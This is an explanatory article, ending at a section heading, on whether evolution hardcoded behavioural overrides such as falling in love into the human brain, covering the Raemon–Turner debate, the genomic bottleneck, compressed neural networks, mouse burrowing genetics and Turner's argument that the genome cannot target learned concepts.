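# Did evolution build hardcoded behavioural overrides into the human brain?

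## The claim that falling in love is a built-in override

Some human behaviour needs no learning. Newborns suck, cold people shiver, and anyone who holds their breath long enough will breathe in whether they want to or not. Other behaviour, like filing a tax return, comes from experience. Most of what people care about falls somewhere in between, and people have long argued over where to draw the line. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, traces the argument to Plato, who thought that people have some knowledge before any experience, and to later empiricists such as Locke and Hume, who thought that all knowledge comes from experience. Plato had no good account of how unlearned knowledge could get into a mind. Under Darwin's theory, people could inherit it because natural selection favoured ancestors who had it.

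A behaviour is hardcoded if the genome specifies circuitry for that particular behaviour, so that nobody has to learn it. An override is a hardcoded response that, once triggered, takes priority over the plans a person has learned or reasoned their way to. Breathing in against one's will is an override. It is much less clear whether falling in love, caring for a child or wanting power is one too.

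### Raemon's claim and Turner's reply

In July 2022 Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, argued that falling in love is an override. The post, *Limerence Messes Up Your Rationality Real Bad, Yo*, warns readers about limerence, the psychologist Dorothy Tennov's word for the intrusive, obsessive early state of being in love. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *Love and Limerence* (2021), Tennov writes that limerence excludes all rivals to the person already chosen, even the most beautiful person alive.

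Raemon told a story in which evolution gave people abstract reasoning because it solves problems, then added "a massive hardcoded override" for times when they should be having children instead of building rockets. He said evolution had also installed overrides for power, money and status. His evidence was mostly his own experience. Twice he believed he was keeping someone at a safe emotional distance, and both times he became involved with them. One romance went fine, and he counts the other among the greatest mistakes of his life. After a week's distance, his earlier thinking seemed silly to him, as though he had been on a drug. He worried most about slight distortions in judgment, because they lead people to take the next step, much as a first drink makes a second more likely.

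Alex Turner objected in the comments under Raemon's post. Turner is an AI alignment researcher (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and *The heritability of human values* places him at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI at the time. He wrote that nobody has observed an override. Raemon had inferred one from feeling more inclined to settle down in certain situations and from other people's reports of the same. Turner found this inference very implausible and thought it mattered for AI alignment. His main reason, set out in his essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, was that a genome cannot encode in advance where a brain will store the concepts it learns.

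Raemon replied by asking what he and Turner would still disagree about if they dropped the phrase "hardcoded override". He said that most people do some behaviour X in some situation Y far more reliably than they do most other things, and asked what could explain that other than selection for a strong drive to do X. He suspected Turner of demanding more rigour here than people demand elsewhere.

Turner replied that he had other hypotheses, though he did not spell them out, and that a person can reasonably doubt an explanation without having a better one. The lack of an alternative so far is weak evidence for the first idea anyone had. He added that "evolution selected for a strong drive" does not describe a mechanism. Evolution selects among genes, which eventually affect the adult brain through a long series of steps, and it does not select directly for a wish to settle down at twenty-three.

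Raemon then softened his claim, saying that by "hardcoded" he had meant "something less specific" than Turner had assumed. Turner's essay allowed that a genome could wire up responses to simple sensory signals, and Raemon had no firm view that limerence required anything more abstract. He also said he had not thought about which mechanisms were plausible. By the end of the exchange, Raemon was defending only the view that people inherit something that makes them fall in love, without specifying what it is.

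### Selection, mechanism and behaviour

The original claim combines three claims. The historical one is that ancestors who became infatuated, and stayed with a partner long enough to raise children, left more descendants. The second is that the genome builds a circuit whose job is to bring this about. The third is that people in love visibly neglect their projects and misjudge their partners. Raemon had decent grounds for the claim about behaviour, and the historical claim is plausible, but neither establishes that the genome builds such a circuit.

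Biologists learned to keep these apart some time ago. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers and thought all of them legitimate. Two were what he called proximate causes, which acted on the bird's physiology. The days had shortened past a certain point, and a mass of cold air came through on the 25th. The other two he called ultimate causes, because they act through thousands of generations of selection. Warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, and the warbler has inherited a constitution that responds to the right signals, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacks. Mayr thought many heated arguments in biology came from one person talking about proximate causes while the other talked about ultimate ones, which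 describes Raemon and Turner's disagreement rather well.

Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), drew finer distinctions two years later. *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020) recounts that he wanted ethology to ask four questions about any behaviour: what causes it, how it develops in the individual, what use it is, and how it evolved. He had reason to be careful, because critics had attacked his 1951 description of instinct as a built-in motivational system that worked something like a hydraulic mechanism. They objected to both the assumption of innateness and the physiology, and Beer reports that Tinbergen largely conceded.

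John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, warned in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) against confusing the evolutionary process with the psychological mechanism, and so treating whatever selection "aims" at as the organism's own aim. In their view, people carry out adaptations, the mechanisms that worked for their ancestors, rather than strive to maximize their descendants. A man who likes sugar, for example, is not trying to have more grandchildren. Likewise, infatuation need not contain any representation of children, even if children are the reason it exists.

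Tooby and Cosmides still do not side with Turner. They hold that emotions are adaptations that match specialized modes of operation to situations that kept recurring in the ancestral past. This view is similar to Raemon's but more careful, and falling in love would be an obvious candidate for such a mode. So one can fully accept the distinction between process and mechanism and still believe that the brain has many inherited mechanisms.

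Turner took the distinction too far. He wrote that, given the genome, evolution's influence on human values is "screened off": someone who knew exactly what the genome specifies would learn nothing more about the brain from the history of selection. That's true, but nobody can work out the brain's circuits from a genome, and until someone can, the history of selection is a clue to what the genome contains. Carruthers treats the likelihood that selection would have favoured a trait as one of three kinds of evidence that the trait is unlearned, along with its being universal in humans and its appearing early in infancy. He insists that these are only evidence of innateness, not innateness itself.

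Turner's parallel with GPT-3 is more persuasive. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is bad at parity checking, which means telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. This weakness resulted from the network design its developers chose and from training it to predict text. Nobody concludes that they installed machinery to make it fail. Turner thought it was just as poor an argument to say that evolution must have hardcoded an impulse to punish because most people want to punish those who wrong them.

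The parallel with GPT-3 shows that a reliable behaviour need not have a dedicated mechanism behind it. It is weaker against Raemon's full argument, because selection plausibly favoured people who bonded with partners and looked after their children, whereas OpenAI did not select GPT-3 for its failures at parity. A behaviour that is both reliable and useful for reproduction is better evidence of some inherited preparation than one that is merely reliable. But that preparation could take many forms, and an override is only one of them.

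### The brain regions and the learning rule

Four parts of the brain matter for what follows. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, does much of the brain's perceiving and planning, and stores much of what a person has learned. The striatum lies beneath it and helps select actions. Its connections change as a person experiences how actions turn out. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the state of the body and helps control hunger, thirst, temperature, many hormones and much of sexual behaviour. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing and reflexes such as gagging, and contains many of the cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger with a large role in learning.

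The hypothalamus and brainstem are in constant two-way communication with the cortex, and much of what these regions do together involves learning. It is therefore too simple to describe an override as the hypothalamus or brainstem taking control of behaviour from the cortex.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. Reward, in this technical sense, is a signal that makes whatever led up to it more likely to happen again, and it may or may not come with a pleasant feeling. In the simplest version the learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward something tends to bring, and corrects it after each try:

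V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

Here r is the reward received and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a child expects nothing from a tin (V = 0), finds a biscuit worth 1 each time she opens it, and learns at a rate of 0.5. Her estimate rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The gap between what she gets and what she expected shrinks each time, so her learning slows. Many dopamine cells fire roughly in line with that gap.

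The genome only has to specify that sugar on the tongue produces reward and build something that learns, without specifying anything about tins. Drives such as hunger work this way. They are inherited sources of motivation that make some outcomes rewarding and leave the means of reaching them to be learned.

A commenter on Raemon's post described crushes in a way that fits this rule well. Bored in middle-school lessons, the commenter would imagine pleasant situations with a girl. The daydreams were rewarding, which made the commenter like her more, which made the next daydream more rewarding, and this led to some very intense crushes. One person's introspection doesn't prove much, but it is the kind of alternative Raemon had asked Turner for, because a loop of ordinary reward and learning might produce something as gripping as limerence without any circuit for interrupting a person's plans.

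### Five explanations of one behaviour

Pouring sour milk down the sink is a less charged example than love. Most people do it when they smell that the milk has gone off, and at least five kinds of explanation would fit this behaviour.

1. A hardcoded response. The smell sets off an inherited circuit that wrinkles the nose, turns the head away and makes the person gag. They need no previous experience of sour milk.
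2. A hardcoded drive. The genome makes the smell unpleasant and does nothing else. People find out for themselves what gets rid of it, whether that's pouring the milk away or checking the date in the shop.
3. An inherited bias in learning. The smell means nothing at first, but people inherit a readiness to connect sickness with whatever they last ate or drank. One bad glass is enough to put them off. A flashing light before the sickness would have taught them little.
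4. Convergent learning. People have no special equipment for the problem. Milk goes sour in every kitchen and stomachs are much alike, so general trial and error brings nearly everyone to the same habit.
5. Culture. A parent pulled a face and said not to drink it. In another country the parents serve soured milk at breakfast and the children like it.

Someone who only watched people at the sink could not tell these apart. Mayr gives two examples of the same problem in birds. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow, yet as soon as it is independent it seeks out other young cowbirds, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. Both birds ordinarily end up with their own kind, but the cowbird has inherited a template of what to look for, while the gosling has inherited only a readiness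 to acquire one.

The five explanations can also combine. Carruthers notes that bitter tastes are innately aversive, yet people come to enjoy them, as they do food with chili. In these cases, experience changes an inherited dislike. Love could easily be a similar mixture. If so, asking whether it is inherited won't establish whether it is an override, because drives and learning biases are also inherited and neither is an override.

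### A working test for an override

None of the writers above offers a test that distinguishes an override from rival explanations, so the following test is this reference's own. A behaviour is an override if it meets three conditions.

- The trigger is inherited. At least one thing sets the response off without the person having learned to react to it, though other triggers may become attached through experience.
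- The response is inherited. What follows has a definite form that nobody had to learn.
- The response has priority. Once under way, it tends to win against what the person has learned, planned or decided.

Breath-holding passes the test easily. Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, the brainstem drives an inward breath, and nobody can resist indefinitely. Hunger is a drive with an inherited trigger, but people don't inherit a way of making lunch. Hunger also doesn't always take priority, since people fast for religious reasons and hunger strikers have refused food until they died. Gagging on the sour milk might pass the test, but pouring it down the sink would not.

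Priority has to be a matter of degree. Carruthers calls it a fallacy to equate "innate" with "unalterable", and points out that people can overcome some inherited biases with effort. Raemon himself thought that willpower could hold off an unwise romance, though it would take more willpower as the attraction grew. So a response meets the test if it usually takes priority, even if it doesn't always.

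One commenter argued that if producing children is the default, then abstract reasoning and rocket-building are the override, which people have imposed on themselves. The test rules this out by definition, because nobody inherits a plan to build a rocket. But the objection to the metaphor is reasonable. Calling love an override assumes that a brain normally runs on considered plans and that love interrupts them. That is a claim about mechanism and needs its own evidence.

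Raemon's description of limerence is evidence almost entirely about priority, since it shows that limerence overrode the plans he made. But learned behaviours often override plans too. A man may resolve to stop checking his phone at dinner and check it anyway, even though he has no inherited circuit for phones. Overriding a plan therefore doesn't show that limerence is built in.

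## How much behaviour a genome can specify

Falling in love can be a hardcoded override only if the genome can hold enough information to specify it. The human genome holds far less information than the human brain, which seems at first to be a serious problem for the idea that complicated behaviour is built in.

### Why the genome cannot be a wiring list

DNA is a long chain of paired chemical units called base pairs, and the human genome has about 3.1 billion of them. Each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information, so the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares this amount to about an hour of streaming video.

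The usable amount is probably much smaller. Barely 2% of the genome, about 16 megabytes, consists of genes in the usual sense, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*. Some of the rest, perhaps much of it, helps switch genes on and off. This part includes hundreds of thousands of enhancers, possibly millions, and biologists haven't located them all. If a tenth of the genome were useful, that would be 78 megabytes to specify the liver and the skin as well as the brain.

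Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, sets this against the brain's wiring. He assumes about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. To record where one synapse leads, you have to pick out one neuron from 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list then needs

10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Using the more precise count of 86 billion neurons brings the 37 bits down to 36 and hardly changes the ratio. (Zador rounds the gap up to six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold.) The list also leaves out how strong each connection is.

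Small animals have enough room in their genomes to specify all their neural wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a complete grid of which neuron connects to which would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome holds some 200 million bits, enough to store the grid two thousand times. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

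A human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but it can specify rules for making them. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Other rules use molecules on cell surfaces to guide growing nerve fibres to their targets. A genome can also specify one small circuit that development repeats many times. Zador calls the need to encode a brain's wiring in a much smaller set of instructions the genomic bottleneck.

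One of his examples shows why a short instruction isn't enough to hardcode a behaviour. Given the rules of the board game Go, he writes, a single instruction to find the network that plays Go best could specify that network. The instruction is very short, but it leaves out how to find the network, which in a person would take years of practice. A hardcoded behaviour needs rules that development can turn into a working circuit without practice.

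Zador thinks many such rules have evolved. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. He imagines two species that end up equally capable. One starts life at 98% of its adult performance, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is more useful when the world changes too fast for genes to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

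Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. This is convincing for spiders but much less so for people, who, as he notes, spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

### Compressing a network into a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested the bottleneck on artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The weights normally start out random, so an untrained network can't do the task. The researchers wanted to know whether a much smaller set of numbers could generate weights that worked from the start.

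A large "p-network" did the task, and a small "g-network" stood in for the genome. Every unit in the p-network had a label made of ones and zeros, representing the molecular tags on a real neuron. The g-network took the labels of any two units and produced the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generated the whole p-network.

To train the pair, the researchers repeated a cycle:

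1. Train the p-network briefly on its task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights as closely as its small size allows.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's imperfect copy, and start again.

They wanted a g-network G that made the following quantity as small as possible:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀(G) is the p-network's error before any training of its own, H(G) is the amount of information in the g-network, and γ sets how heavily size counts against accuracy. In practice, they fixed the size and then reduced the error.

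The results for recognizing images were as follows. Both tasks had ten categories, so guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Score before training | Score of a normally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

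When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to chance. So the g-network had encoded a specific pattern of wiring, not just a good mixture of strong and weak connections.

The method also worked for behaviour. A p-network of 3.3 million weights played the video game BeamRider very well on its first attempt, even after roughly 3,500-fold compression. A simulated cheetah also ran well on its first attempt, though with only 4.9-fold compression. Normally trained cheetahs often learned to tumble forward or slide on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran conventionally, so compression seems to have favoured simple, general solutions.

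The networks compressed for the photographs started with a higher score but then improved at the usual rate, so compression didn't make them better learners. A network compressed for digits learned to recognize clothes slightly more slowly than a random one, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits.

The digit result is the most interesting for the debate about overrides because it is good evidence that complicated abilities can have short descriptions. Fewer than 2,000 numbers were enough to build a network that recognized the ten digits with no training, although human children need to be taught them.

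The result is weaker evidence that natural selection could find those descriptions. In each cycle, what the p-network had learned went back into the g-network, as if parents could write their own experience into their children's DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, although they argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. Every pixel and every answer also had a fixed label, whereas a concept that a person learns has no fixed label that a genome could use. The 3,500-fold compression is also far short of 600,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest workable g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so larger networks might compress much further, but they didn't test anything close to the size of a brain.

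*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the small network encodes a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of one exact value. This version does better than the original when the compression is severe.

Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, used an evolutionary algorithm, which is closer to natural selection. They evolved a small generator that took the positions of two neurons and the animal's age, and produced the connection between them at that age. The resulting networks steered a simulated animal that had to swim along with moving stripes or towards a light. Generators selected at a single age generally failed at other ages. Those selected at only three ages usually worked throughout development, including at ages not used for selection, even though the wiring changed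 substantially. One compact set of rules can therefore produce different circuits at different ages. However, the researchers decided when each neuron appeared and where it sat, so the generator did only part of what a genome does.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues used a small network to generate only the links between repeated modules of a larger one. They tested it on memory tasks, including parity checking. When the researchers trained the links directly, the number of values to learn grew steadily as the task got harder. When the small network generated the links, that number stayed almost constant, and in networks with small modules the links also withstood random damage better. But the researchers still had to train the larger network's output connections. These networks are therefore better models of an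 animal born with useful circuitry that it must learn to use than of one born with a finished behaviour.

### The genome as a generative model

None of these g-networks contains a picture of the network it builds. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, think the same is true of real genomes. They reject the popular comparison with a blueprint because stretches of DNA don't correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. They also have doubts about calling the genome a program, which suggests explicit instructions carried out in order. A recipe is a closer comparison, since a cook can leave much of the work to chemistry, but they find it too vague to build a theory on.

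"The Genomic Code", a paper by Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney, proposes that the genome is a generative model and compares it to a variational autoencoder, a type of AI system. Such a system might train on thousands of pictures of horses. Its encoder compresses each picture into a few numbers, and its decoder expands those numbers back into a picture. Because there are so few numbers, they come to capture what horses have in common. Given new numbers, the decoder produces pictures of new horses, each slightly different. In this comparison, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the compressed numbers and the growing embryo is the decoder. Unlike an autoencoder, the embryo also has to build its own decoding machinery as it grows.

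The comparison is only an analogy so far, and Mitchell and Cheney list the "data format" of the genome's model among the questions they can't answer. But the comparison does show how the word "hardcoded" can mislead. If they are right, the information about any one trait is spread over many genes that also do other things, so no stretch of DNA holds an instruction like "fall in love". The genome could still specify an override, because the information for the circuits that control breathing is spread out in the same way, and those circuits develop reliably in nearly everyone.

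### Burrowing in mice

The burrows of North American mice show what real genomes have done, which simulations can only suggest. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel down to a nest, then a second tunnel that rises from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can burst out through the other end. The deer mouse, a close relative, digs a short, simple burrow with no escape tunnel.

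In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) put laboratory-raised mice of both species into enclosures filled with 700 kilograms of packed sand. After two nights they took the mice out and made casts of the burrows. None of the mice had touched sand or dug a burrow before, yet each species built its own kind of burrow.

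Parents don't seem to teach the design either. Oldfield mice raised by deer mice still dig the oldfield burrow (Hoekstra and Robinson, 2022, *Behavioral genetics and genomics*). They begin digging at 19 days old, before weaning, and their first burrows are smaller but have the adult shape.

The two species can interbreed, which allowed Weber and colleagues to look for the genes involved. All the first-generation hybrids dug like oldfield mice. The researchers then mated these hybrids with deer mice and tested 272 of the offspring. Each of these offspring had an even chance of carrying the oldfield version at any given place in the genome. If a trait depended on one place, about half the mice should show it, and 46% built an escape tunnel. If it depended on three, about one in eight should inherit all three oldfield versions (½ × ½ × ½), and about one in eight dug an entrance as long as an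 oldfield mouse's. Some mice dug long burrows without an escape tunnel, and others dug short burrows with one.

The results of genetic mapping were consistent with this simple pattern. Three regions, each on a different chromosome, affected the length of the entrance, and each oldfield copy added about 3 centimetres. A region on a fourth chromosome affected the escape tunnel, and mice with the oldfield version were 30% more likely to build one.

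Weber and colleagues mapped the genetic difference between two species that both dig, using the same rhythmic movements of head and limbs. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much genetic information digging itself requires, or that four genes contain the plan of a burrow. The three regions linked to burrow length account for only about 15% of the variation in length, although that may be more than half of the genetic variation. Each region could contain several relevant genes, and Hoekstra and Robinson report later evidence of further genes with small effects. They doubt that there is any gene "for burrowing", and suggest that the longer burrows might come from faster or longer-lasting muscle movements, a changed sequence of movements or a change in the motivation to dig.

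The mice show that evolution can add a useful and fairly intricate behaviour to an animal through a few genetic changes if most of the machinery is already there. Any override for love would also have built on existing machinery, because our ancestors were mating and caring for their young long before they were human.

Burrowing in oldfield mice fits two conditions of the working test for an override well. Sand triggers digging in mice that have never seen it, and they dig a burrow of a definite form without being taught. It is unknown whether digging takes priority over other plans, because a mouse alone in a box of sand has few competing plans.

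A behavioural difference between wild populations is not always inherited. Island and mainland deer mice differ greatly in aggression, and this difference looks just as inherited as the one in their burrows. But Hoekstra and Robinson report that when researchers raised the offspring of wild mice from both places in the same laboratory, no inherited difference appeared.

### Cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem

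If evolution did build overrides, they are more likely to be in some parts of the brain than others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a mostly hardcoded Steering Subsystem, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. An essay in Asterisk by a supporter of his model cites a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Fei Chen and colleagues sorted the cells of the mouse brain into types to make an atlas. They found a disproportionate number of the types in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, including the midbrain.

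The essay argues that Byrnes's model would lead us to expect this. A region that learns its content needs only a fairly generic scaffold and a learning rule, while one that contains many inherited instructions needs many specialized parts. Shuvaev's experiments suggest another reason to take the finding seriously, because the g-network could treat two units differently only if they had different labels. Distinct cell types could serve as such labels, so a region with many types gives the genome more ways to specify which cells should connect.

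Still, the atlas is indirect evidence, because a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do. The hypothalamus and brainstem have many jobs, from releasing hormones to keeping the heart beating, and they might need numerous cell types for those jobs even if all social behaviour were learned. A large number of types in one place also doesn't rule out inherited wiring in the cortex or learning in the hypothalamus. The essay cites other studies that link particular neurons in the mouse hypothalamus to loneliness and to mating, which is stronger evidence about social motives than a count of types. Together, the findings make it quite plausible that mammals have a lot of specialized inherited circuitry in these regions. But a map of cell types in mice can't settle the much more specific question of whether any of that circuitry interrupts a person's plans when they fall in love.

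### The cost of a single override

The gap of 600,000 applies to a list of every connection in the brain, but an override would need only a small fraction of them. Suppose it had 10,000 neurons, each with 100 connections to others in the circuit. Identifying one neuron among 10,000 takes just over 13 bits, so a list of all million connections would take about 1.7 megabytes. That is 0.2% of the genome, or 2% if only a tenth of the genome is functional. The neuron and connection counts are invented, and a real circuit would also need connections to the rest of the brain. But development uses rules instead of lists, which should greatly reduce the information needed.

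An override for love could fit in the genome, but a drive or a bias in learning would fit just as easily, so the genome's size doesn't favour an override. Turner's objection about learned concepts is a more serious problem for Raemon's original claim. A person has to learn who their partner is, and no gene can contain that in advance.

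## Whether the genome can point directly at a learned concept

Someone lying awake in a dark, quiet room can become frightened of dying. There is nothing to see or hear, so a thought must have set off the fear. The simplest way to hardcode this fear would be a circuit that makes a person afraid whenever they think about death. Turner argues that no genome can build such a circuit, and his argument applies equally to thoughts about a partner, a rival or a promotion.

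*The heritability of human values* dates Turner's essay to 7 July 2022 and lists it among several on shard theory, an account of how people come to value things. Turner developed the theory with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. Both men defended the essay's argument against many objections from readers.

### Turner's argument step by step

The argument runs roughly as follows, with death as the example.

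1. People form the concept of death from experience. It belongs to their world model, the whole body of concepts and predictions that a brain uses to represent its surroundings.
2. The world model is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections.
3. So the neurons that come to represent death, and the pattern of activity they use, differ from person to person. Even the broad area that handles language varies.
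4. To wire a fear circuit to the concept, the genome would have to specify in advance which neurons to connect and what activity the circuit should respond to.
5. It can't, because neither is settled until the person has learned the concept. So the genome can't hardcode a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays quiet otherwise.

Turner calls this problem information inaccessibility, a name he took from AI. Suppose developers want to make an AI value trees, using a program that looks inside the AI and counts how many trees it believes there are. They can't write this program before training, because they don't yet know which parts of the network will represent trees or how.

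When a simple artificial network starts from random connections, even someone who knew precisely what it would learn couldn't say which unit would end up doing which job. Two units in the same layer can swap places, taking their connections with them, without changing the output. A layer of 10 units therefore has 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements that all compute the same thing, and training settles on one of them more or less by accident. Brains have less freedom than this because neurons have positions and molecular labels before any learning starts, but how much less is the main point of dispute.

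Turner applied the argument to eleven kinds of thought, including thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner, one's family, and whether someone else has higher status. He also included errors of reasoning, such as the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it). In each case he concluded that the genome can't specify a circuit that detects the thought.

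Turner still thinks the genome shapes adult concepts, but indirectly, much as developers shape everything a network learns by choosing its design and training data. A fear of death could be nearly universal without being hardcoded. One commenter pointed out that death is obviously bad for almost anything else a person cares about, so people can work out that they should avoid it. The commenter would also hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal, which evolution never prepared anyone for.

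Another commenter thought a hardcoded fear of death was still possible, because small children put themselves in danger with no apparent fear of dying, as we'd expect if the fear can't appear until they have the concept. The other side replied that the fear should then appear as soon as a child understands death, but adults often have to explain that death is bad and that it isn't a long sleep. Neither side cited a study of children, and both accounts fit these everyday observations fairly well.

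### The exception for sensory cues

The argument doesn't apply to signals that arrive at a predictable place. Retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, are always in the eye, so the genome can build connections to them without any information about what a person will learn. Turner accepted that the genome might build a detector for cute faces this way and have it produce reward.

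A detector like this responds to a pattern of light. It would fire for a doll or a photograph if the pattern were close enough, but not when a parent at work remembers that the baby has a fever. So the exception allows for many inherited responses to faces, bodies, voices and smells, but not for an inherited detector of the thought "she is going to leave me". Evolution might still have linked such thoughts to inherited responses indirectly, by having learned concepts form around inherited cues. Turner allowed for this, and even thought that love of family was not especially inaccessible to the genome, partly because some of a person's family is usually close enough to see and hear.

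Turner's argument rules out only an override whose inherited trigger is a thought. It is therefore compatible with Raemon's softened claim, that people inherit something that makes them fall in love, and would also be compatible with an override triggered by a face or a smell.

### Three possible conclusions and Turner's confidence

Turner wrote that at least one of these must be true:

- The genome solved information inaccessibility, and AI developers could solve it too.
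- The genome solved it in some way that developers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly detect the vast majority of interesting thoughts and concepts.

He favoured the last. The difference between the first two hardly matters for a question about human brains, since under both the genome can point at a learned concept.

The options also overlap more than the format suggests. One commenter thought that evolution had handled about half of Turner's list through rough proxies and that the rest was learned, which makes the first and last options both partly true. Another chose the second option but expected evolution to have hardcoded only a few things. Turner replied, reasonably, that this sounded more like the third. A genome that can detect only two or three concepts fits the wording "the vast majority", but one of them might be the one that matters for love.

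Turner put numbers on his doubts and changed them several times.

| When | Credence | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original essay, July 2022 | under 4% | |
| Soon afterwards | about 8% | a conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher |
| 29 August 2022 | 3% | partly criticisms of the idea of instinct from the 1950s |
| 21 October 2024 | 30% | the discovery of gradient routing |

The numbers don't all refer to quite the same claim. The first was for the claim that evolution produced a circuit that checks whether a person is thinking about other people. The second was for the claim that the genome has access to "several interesting mental events", though Turner added that access to most of them was still highly implausible.

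The last revision is by far the largest, raising the odds from about 1:32 to 3:7, a factor of roughly 14. Gradient routing is a way of training an artificial neural network in which developers choose which parts of the network each example can change. If examples about biology change only one part, most of what the network learns about biology ends up there. Turner thought a genome might similarly be able to send certain kinds of learning to certain areas of the cortex, though he didn't claim to know that it does.

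Turner has abandoned his earlier view, which gave the idea a 3% chance. It is a little odd that a result about artificial networks moved him so far, because neuroscientists had known for decades that parts of the human cortex specialize in similar things from one person to the next. Gradient routing also needs someone to sort the examples. A genome would need its own way to sort them, perhaps a crude detector that marks face-like patterns. It is hard to think of an equivalent for status.

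### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

The second step of the argument relies on the learning-from-scratch hypothesis, which holds that a brain region starts with no useful content and learns all of it during life.

Learning from scratch allows for more inherited structure than the name suggests. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* gave the example of a convolutional network, a common design for recognizing images. Its designers decide that each layer connects to the next one, not to one much further on, and that nearby pixels are related in a way that distant pixels aren't. The commenter still counts the network as learning from scratch if its connection strengths start out random. By the same standard, a genome could specify layers, long-range connections and learning rules for the cortex without putting any knowledge in the cortex.

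The cortex looks much the same all over, which is one reason to believe the hypothesis. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued from this that its different areas probably all work in a similar way and differ mainly in what they connect to. *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) provides more direct evidence. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went into the hearing system on one side of the brain. When the ferrets grew up, they treated lights that reached only this rewired pathway as things they saw rather than heard. The auditory cortex evidently doesn't contain fixed machinery that is good only for sound, though the ferrets saw less sharply through it than through the visual cortex.

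The evidence from early vision is less favourable. Turner gave edge detectors, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle, as an example of something people reliably learn and the genome doesn't directly specify. Artificial networks do learn similar detectors through training. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that vision models also contain curve detectors, which scientists had already found in the visual cortex of animals, and which a network can easily build from edge detectors. This shows that learning is enough to produce such features, but not that animals get them this way. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found neurons tuned to angles in monkeys with no visual experience.

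Supporters of learning from scratch reply that the cortex might learn about edges from the waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes start working. If so, the genome provides both the learning system and some of its training data. That makes it hard to say whether the edge detectors are learned or inherited, since every normal animal gets the same training data in the same order.

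The Müller-Lyer illusion is similarly ambiguous. Two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested people from 16 societies. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari barely saw the illusion at all. The researchers suggested that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among buildings with square corners. Later work makes this doubtful, since children who were born blind see it almost as soon as surgeons restore their sight.

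Turner noted that his argument could hold even if the cortex doesn't learn entirely from scratch. A cortex could begin with edge detectors, or even a rough layout for faces, and the concept of death could still form in an unpredictable place. The argument does require that people vary in where and how they store the particular concept. Nobody has measured this variation well for most concepts, but there is a good deal of evidence about faces.

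### Where the cortex puts faces

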